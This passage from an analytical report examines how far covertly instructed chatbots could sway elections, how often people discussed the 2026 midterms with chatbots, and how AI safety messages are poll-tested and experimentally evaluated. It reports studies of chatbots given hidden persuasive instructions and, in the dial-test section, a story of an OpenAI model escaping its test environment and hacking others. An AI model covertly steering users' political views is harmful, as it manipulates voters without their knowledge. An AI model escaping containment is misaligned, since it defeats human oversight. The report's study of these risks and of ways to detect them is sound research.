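Even the estimate of 57,000 may be too high. The advertisement came from a university, and people respond more readily to universities than to most other organizations. The calculation also assumes that each two-message conversation has the same effect as a survey conversation, in which participants typed a median of four messages. Finally, it assumes that the people least interested in the offer would respond at the same rate as the people Meta showed the advertisement to first.

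For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and, if 1% of the survey effect survives, win 21,000 votes. If 14% survives, the same campaign would win 294,000.

### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise its electorate-wide effect from 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points. Getting half the audience to talk to it, instead of fewer than 1%, would raise the effect to 2.5 points. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital messages in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

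Suppose an ordinary message persuades 1% of the people who see it and an excellent one persuades 3%. If each reaches 50,000 people, the ordinary message persuades 500 and the excellent one 1,500. If the ordinary message reaches 5 million, it persuades 50,000. In the advertising archive described earlier, an advertisement two standard deviations above average would be only about twice as effective as a typical one.

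The two chatbot studies also differed more in the share of people they reached than in how much they persuaded each person. In the field experiment, covert arguments reached about 51% of the people who answered the final survey, nearly 60 times the rate for the paid advertisement, which drew 0.88% of its audience into a conversation. Among people reached, the overt conversation about UBI was about five times as persuasive as the covert arguments. The high exposure in the field experiment came from volunteers whom the researchers paid to use the chatbot every week, so it doesn't predict what a company could achieve.

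Persuasiveness still matters when exposure is fixed. A campaign that has already bought its airtime should show its most persuasive advertisement. A more persuasive message can also reduce exposure. A chatbot that argues at length may persuade more of the people who keep reading but cause others to stop. To examine this, Velez and colleagues took 437 real opening messages and generated new replies using openly persuasive instructions. An automated scorer trained to predict what users like rated the original covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs.

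### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The 2026 midterms produced some of the first large-scale figures on political chatbot use. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Anthropic released for April and May. Anthropic's own *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day. Velez and colleagues searched conversations on their own service for midterm candidates, ballot measures and other election terms.

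| Source and period | What it counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, April and May | Politics and public records | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, September | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Velez and colleagues, August and September | The midterms | 0.74% |
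| Anthropic, Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | Elections or voting | Over 5% |

The rise in political conversations from 0.5% in spring to 5.75% in September mostly reflects a broader definition of politics. The rise in conversations about elections or voting, from 0.51% in September to over 5% on Election Day, is much more likely to be real. Free Systems found a smaller rise around primaries. In eight states that voted in May, the political share of conversations grew by about a fifth compared with 22 states that voted later.

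These are shares of conversations, not people. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections and they are spread randomly among users, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week will have at least one about elections in eight weeks. The proportion will be far lower if a few enthusiasts account for most of them. For a more direct measure, the Pew Research Center polled 5,273 American adults in mid-October, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

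Claude's users are not a random sample of chatbot users either, let alone of voters. As in the field experiment, though, few conversations with Claude offered an opening to discuss politics. Immigration came up in 0.3% of them, abortion in 0.04%, and economic problems in 1.8%.

### Voters who ask for advice

The case for greater concern starts with people who choose to ask chatbots about politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a 40-year-old man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it which issues he cared about, and it compared the candidates on them. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Anthropic similarly reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures.

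Conversations in which voters ask a chatbot about candidates avoid several of the obstacles that weakened covert persuasion. The voter chooses the subject, reads the answer with a decision in mind and may vote soon afterwards, leaving little time for the effect to fade. Many will know almost nothing about the candidates, and field experiments on campaign contact found larger effects when voters had no party label to guide them. However, Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. Both arguments could apply to the same voter, who may have firm views on the president and none on a county judge.

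A group can make up a larger share of voters than of adults, because many adults don't vote. Free Systems expected 40% to 45% of American adults to vote in the midterms. If everyone in Pew's 8% voted, they would make up 18% to 20% of the electorate. If a biased answer then moved those voters by 5 points in a judicial race, the result would shift by about 1 point. That is an upper limit, because some of the 8% will not have voted and others will have looked up only polling places or candidates for governor.

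Chatbots seldom recommend a candidate. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind. In one case described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a liberal Democrat wanted to stop a Republican in a mayoral primary, and Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. The voter had asked for a strategy, so this was not covert persuasion, but the same answer given to thousands of people with the same aim could affect a close race.

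Answers that follow each user's preferences would have a different effect. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots might reinforce people's existing leanings and make them more confident. If Democrats and Republicans both became surer of their choices, the average effect on vote choice could be close to zero, although turnout might change.

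Chatbot use may also keep growing. About half of American adults already use chatbots, according to Pew figures that NPR cites. Suppose half of voters use one, a single company supplies 40% of those users, and covert instructions move its users by 1 percentage point, as in the field experiment. The electorate would move by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points. If each persuaded voter switched between two candidates, the margin would change by 0.4 points, enough to decide a very close election. Under the experiment's confidence interval, the 0.2-point shift could be as large as 0.7 points, or it could be 0.3 points in the opposite direction. An effect on views of an unfamiliar policy may also be a poor guide to the effect on candidate choice.

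A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more openly, and users might notice. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD, compared with 1.55 SD after the overt conversation). They were also slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD), though they sent about as many messages during the experiment. Outsiders could also detect a covert campaign by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more one-sided.

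## How AI safety messages are tested

Organizations that want governments to regulate AI test their messages on the public to find out whether warnings about extinction, job losses or harm to children win support for new laws. Many of these tests measure existing support for a policy or how convincing people find a message, not whether the message persuades them. Only some include the control group needed to measure a message's effect.

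### Policy polls

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI, recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted their answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Most questions made people choose between two policies.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
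|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on data centres fell 19 points when the alternative to it changed, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The poll can estimate the split among likely voters when given these choices in these words, but not the split after a campaign for one side.

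The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, the margin for a simple random sample of about 540 people. It accounts for random sampling error but not for differences between people on opt-in panels and other voters. The institute reports that YouGov got similar answers when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. This is mildly reassuring, though YouGov's respondents also belong to an online panel.

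The most popular idea in the survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, with 86% in favour. An advertisement's effect is the change in support it causes, however high support already is. If 86% of people support an off switch without seeing an advertisement for it and 87% support it after seeing one, the effect is 1 point. An advertisement that raises support for a less popular policy from 40% to 48% is eight times as effective. An advertisement for the off switch could raise support by at most 14 points, because only 14% of people don't already support it.

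People can also support a policy without caring much about it. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that does research for Democrats, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other in a year. Question wording also matters. When people were asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, but when they were asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Much of the difference comes from the share who took neither side, which was 43% on the first question and 15% on the second.

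Some polls build an opponent's argument into the question. Blue Rose asked 6,594 people whether the government should prioritise workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for technology companies, even if that limited the companies' profits. Respondents favoured workers by 58% to 20%. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. These answers show that support survives one sentence of counterargument, but a real opposition campaign would repeat the argument for months through politicians whom voters trust.

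Pollsters can test the words of public figures in the same way. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly 6,200 Americans saw five quotations without the speakers' names. Toscano and Stone ran it for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Of the respondents, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to use moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people. Statements in favour of AI by Sam Altman, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen won 38%, 35% and 32% agreement.

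The ranking shows which statements more voters already accept. Even Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation had slightly more agreement than disagreement (32% to 31%). The ranking is weak evidence about which statements would change minds, since someone can endorse moral discernment and still oppose every proposed law. Leaving out the speakers' names tests the words alone, but an advertisement featuring Hawley would also signal his party.

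### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment. They told each person that a Democratic or Republican candidate took one of three positions, and asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Limiting state regulation of AI and speeding up permits for data centres' power supplies each hurt them in some states.

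Toscano and Stone assigned the positions at random, so they could fairly compare people's answers about each one. But people are bad at reporting how a fact has changed their vote. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a pollster asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant they supported him anyway. When people had a chance to state their overall opinion first, they reported much less change.

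Graham and Coppock checked such questions against randomized experiments. According to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the "more or less likely" question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons. Asking people for their opinion, and then what it would have been if they had not known the information, gave the wrong direction in only 3. The candidate experiment is therefore decent evidence that voters prefer liability to limits on state laws, but it cannot show how many votes either position would move.

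Noah Wilson asked 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives and the rest recruited through Prolific, to read one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, but the study had no control group, and readers could easily guess which answer Wilson hoped for. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Wilson interprets the Cohen's f of 0.23 as a moderate effect on concern, but it measures how much concern differed between the four groups, not how much the texts raised it.

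### Choosing the most compelling message

One of the more elaborate published tests of AI risk messages comes from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers used demographic quotas and weighted the answers by factors including 2024 vote.

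Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

Each message appeared more than three times per person on average, so the test measured people's preferences fairly precisely. But people can choose the most compelling of four messages without being persuaded by it. For example, someone who already worries about losing their job may pick a message on jobs without changing any opinion. The scores are also relative, so they would look much the same if all 18 messages worked, if none did, or if some backfired. And a message on jobs might raise support for retraining workers without raising support for safety tests on advanced AI, which many AI safety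 groups want.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality, lowered the mental-health theme's average score. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. A different set of three messages on extinction might have done better or worse. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story. The typical difference was small, and the option that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study. A general rule about themes is therefore a poor substitute for testing the message a campaign will actually use.

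### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

Researchers have long debated whether people's ratings of a message's effectiveness can be used to measure how well it persuades. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. But researchers usually calculate such correlations across people, and a campaign needs to compare messages. These two analyses can give opposite results. Consider an invented test of two messages on the same policy. Without any message, supporters rate the policy 70 out of 100 and opponents rate it 30.

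| Message | Group | Rating of the message (0 to 10) | Support for the policy afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supporters | 9 | 72 | 2 |
| A | Opponents | 5 | 32 | 2 |
| B | Supporters | 7 | 76 | 6 |
| B | Opponents | 3 | 36 | 6 |

Ratings and support have a correlation of 0.85 across the four rows, because supporters like messages on their own side. Yet message B is three times as persuasive as message A, even though message A gets better ratings.

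*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* used ratings of many COVID-19 messages to choose four for randomized tests. All four raised people's intentions to follow health advice compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes.

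However, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings of advertisements against vaping predicted later outcomes in a randomized trial. This makes ratings more credible as a sign that an advertisement is working on a person, but it does not establish that the highest-rated of several AI safety messages will persuade the most voters.

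### Dial tests in focus groups

In a dial test, people turn a dial while watching or listening to a message to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to catastrophic risks, and ends with specific regulations.

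The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect".

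That conclusion is plausible, but the design can't establish it. Between the rounds, Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The news had also changed. Any of these changes, or a different set of participants, could have improved the reaction. A randomized test would have given both scripts to comparable people in the same week.

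Participants in the first round supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this holds among voters, a message could greatly increase fear of AI without adding much support for those policies. Focus groups are a good source of hypotheses like this and of the words people use when they object, but they are too small and too unrepresentative to estimate what share of conservatives would respond the same way.

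Engagious also tested an anti-regulation script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of its claims. Companies that oppose regulation have little reason to publish their own message tests, so testing a script like this is a useful substitute, but their advertising agencies might write a more convincing one.

### Opinions before and after

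Researchers can also measure opinions before and after people see a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard book event on AI, the median estimate of the existential risk from unrestrained development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend and gave their second estimates right after the talk, so the 20-point rise doesn't show how much the same talk would change the views of voters at large.

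As part of a larger experiment on Prolific, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*) surveyed 97 people before and after giving them a packet of articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these people had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed.

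The finding on safety testing is less secure than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the articles, in the same order for everyone. If the second set was harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have appeared to fall even without the articles. Participants randomly assigned to read neutral articles about AI answered the same two sets of questions, so they were a better comparison. Subtracting their change in confidence would remove the effect of any difference between the questions, and of just spending half an hour thinking about AI.

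The main experiment used this kind of comparison to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes people's views. Among 718 readers of otherwise similar articles, the wording made little or no difference to nearly every outcome. One weakness is that Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test after reading. Among those who read about language models, this removed 12.5% of one group and 19% of the other, which could have made the groups slightly less alike.

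### Randomized tests of AI risk messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risk from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

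The existential-risk headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects equal about 7 and 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31, only about 3 points out of 100, and was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

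So messages on extinction can change beliefs about extinction, even though people in Trippenbach and colleagues' test found them the least compelling. These results are compatible because one study measured beliefs and the other measured how compelling people found the messages. People in the headline experiments still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The direction of the effect probably carries over to American voters who have just read such headlines, but its size may not. Changing people's beliefs about what AI can do also does not necessarily change their support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition on responsible AI in their first two experiments, but their article concentrates on beliefs.

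Blue Rose Research ran a much larger set of experiments, testing more than 1,000 social media videos between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos with a populist message on AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In the sample script, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate most jobs, then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Viewers may have liked the benefits and cared little about AI. The result could help a Democratic campaign choose its advertisements, but it is poor evidence that warnings about AI increase support for regulating it.

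### How many people a test needs

Suppose a group wants to know which of two messages wins more support on a yes-or-no question. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of people who must see each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who would say yes after each message. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When both shares are near one half, the square brackets come to about 0.5. For a gap of 5 percentage points, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570.

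The last column of the table uses the price of $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their campaign simulations.

| True gap between the messages | People per message | Cost of comparing two messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 390 | $2,000 |
| 5 pp | 1,570 | $7,900 |
| 3 pp | 4,360 | $22,000 |
| 2 pp | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 1 pp | 39,200 | $196,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large between two messages takes about four times as many people. If Trippenbach and colleagues had split their 1,063 people between two messages, with about 530 in each group, they could have reliably detected only gaps of about 9 points or more. With 18 messages and a control group, each group would have had 56 people. A message would then have needed an effect of about 26 points to be reliably detected, and few political messages have effects close to that size.

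Testing claims about subgroups requires far more people. Suppose 12% of those 1,063 people were aged 18 to 24. A comparison of two messages would then have about 64 young people in each group, enough to detect a gap of 25 points. To detect a 5-point gap among young people, a researcher would need 1,570 of them per message. Finding that many in a general sample would require about 13,000 people of all ages per message.

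Showing that the gap between two messages differs between groups takes an even larger sample. If a sample has equal numbers of men and women, detecting that one message's lead is 5 points larger among women than among men takes about 6,300 people per message.

Published reports often make such claims from much smaller groups. Toscano and Stone divided their respondents by three kinds of state, two political leanings, two candidate parties and three policy positions, which made 36 groups of about 170 people on average. They conclude that Republican candidates in strongly Republican states may lose substantial support for opposing state AI laws. That may be true, but with groups this small, a test would often miss even a 15-point difference between two of them, and some of the differences that look large will be due to chance.

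Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk in their summary as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it ranks second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They asked each person many questions, so their estimates of preferences are more precise than these calculations suggest, but those estimates still don't measure persuasion effects.

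### When a cheap test is good enough

Many small organizations can't afford samples this large. Even weak evidence from a cheap test could still improve on a campaigner's judgement, because political practitioners barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade.

With a small sample, a group could choose a better message by using ratings than by running a randomized test. Suppose 18 messages have true effects with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the group can afford to survey 1,063 people. If it randomly assigns each person to one message and asks a yes-or-no question, about 59 people will see each message, and the noise will be much larger than the true differences between messages. On average, the winning message's true effect will be only 0.3 points better than that of a message chosen at random.

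Now suppose everyone rates several of the messages instead, and the average ratings correlate at 0.41 with the messages' true effects. The top-rated message would then be about 0.7 points better than a randomly chosen one. The randomized test would need roughly 9,000 people to do as well.

This argument depends on the correlation across messages, which nobody has established for messages about AI. If it were below about 0.15, the small randomized test would be the better way to choose a message. Ratings also don't estimate how much the chosen message persuades, so they are of little use to a group that wants to forecast votes.

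Cheap tests are most useful for removing bad messages. Participants in Engagious's first round did not accept that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not feel dumber. A dozen people can reveal a problem like that in an evening. Ratings from a few hundred more could then cut a long list to the three or four messages worth testing properly.

A group can also save money by asking people about their attitudes or intentions instead of tracking their behaviour. O'Keefe's review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, covered 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that messages' relative success was similar for all three outcomes. If that applies to AI policy, a survey question can often identify the better message, though the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a reason for caution.

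### Designing a test that would transport

A group that has narrowed its list to three messages and wants results that apply to American voters should randomly assign people to one of the messages or to a placebo of the same length and format. A placebo on an unrelated subject allows researchers to measure the message's whole effect, including any effect of bringing AI to mind, while a neutral placebo about AI isolates the effect of the warning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used the second kind, assigning AI experts to read either an essay on the dangers of technology or a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk.

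Where the budget allows, participants should come from a voter file, an official list of registered voters. These files show who has voted before, so researchers can compare the people who take part with those who ignore the invitation. A cheaper sample can work if researchers weight it to match voters on the traits that change the message's effect. For AI messages, those traits may include how much people have already heard about AI risk. At the Harvard event, listeners already familiar with the subject changed their views less, and most of Engagious's participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. The same message may become less persuasive as such stories spread.

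Weighting raises the number of people needed. If it reduces precision as much as the AI Policy Institute's margin of error implies, a study that needed 1,570 people per group would need about 2,900. Also asking for opinions before the message lowers the number, by about half if people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. A separate survey some days earlier is better than asking right before the message, because people who have just stated an opinion may want to appear consistent.

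Half of each group should then see an opposing message, preferably one written by people who believe it. Suppose message A has an effect of 6 points alone and 1 point after a rebuttal, while message B has effects of 4 and 3. A would look better in a test without opposition, even though B would do better in a campaign with active opponents. Those opponents can cite evidence that a policy fails, which lowers support for it about as much as evidence that it works raises support, according to the systematic review *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*.

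Researchers should ask for opinions again a few weeks later. If only 60% of people return, each group would need to start with about 4,800 people to end with 2,900, before any reduction the earlier survey allows. Four groups of that size would cost about $48,000 at $2.50 per person, and recruiting from a voter file would probably cost more.

The test should also offer people an action that requires some effort or sacrifice, such as signing a real petition under their own name, writing to a representative or giving away part of their payment. Few people may do it, but a gap of a given size is easier to detect when nearly everyone does the same thing, because responses vary less. If one message gets 4% of people to write to Congress and another gets 6%, researchers need about 1,900 people per message to detect the difference, compared with about 9,800 for a 2-point gap on an evenly divided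 question.

Finally, the group should test the winning message again on new people, because luck probably helped it win. The group could do this outside a survey by mailing or advertising the message to randomly chosen voters and later asking them and a control group for their opinions. AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* shows why this step is worth paying for. Messages meant to increase trust in elections had produced large effects in survey experiments, but when a real campaign used similar messages in a field experiment in Texas during the 2024 election, they did not raise conservative voters' general confidence in elections or their turnout.
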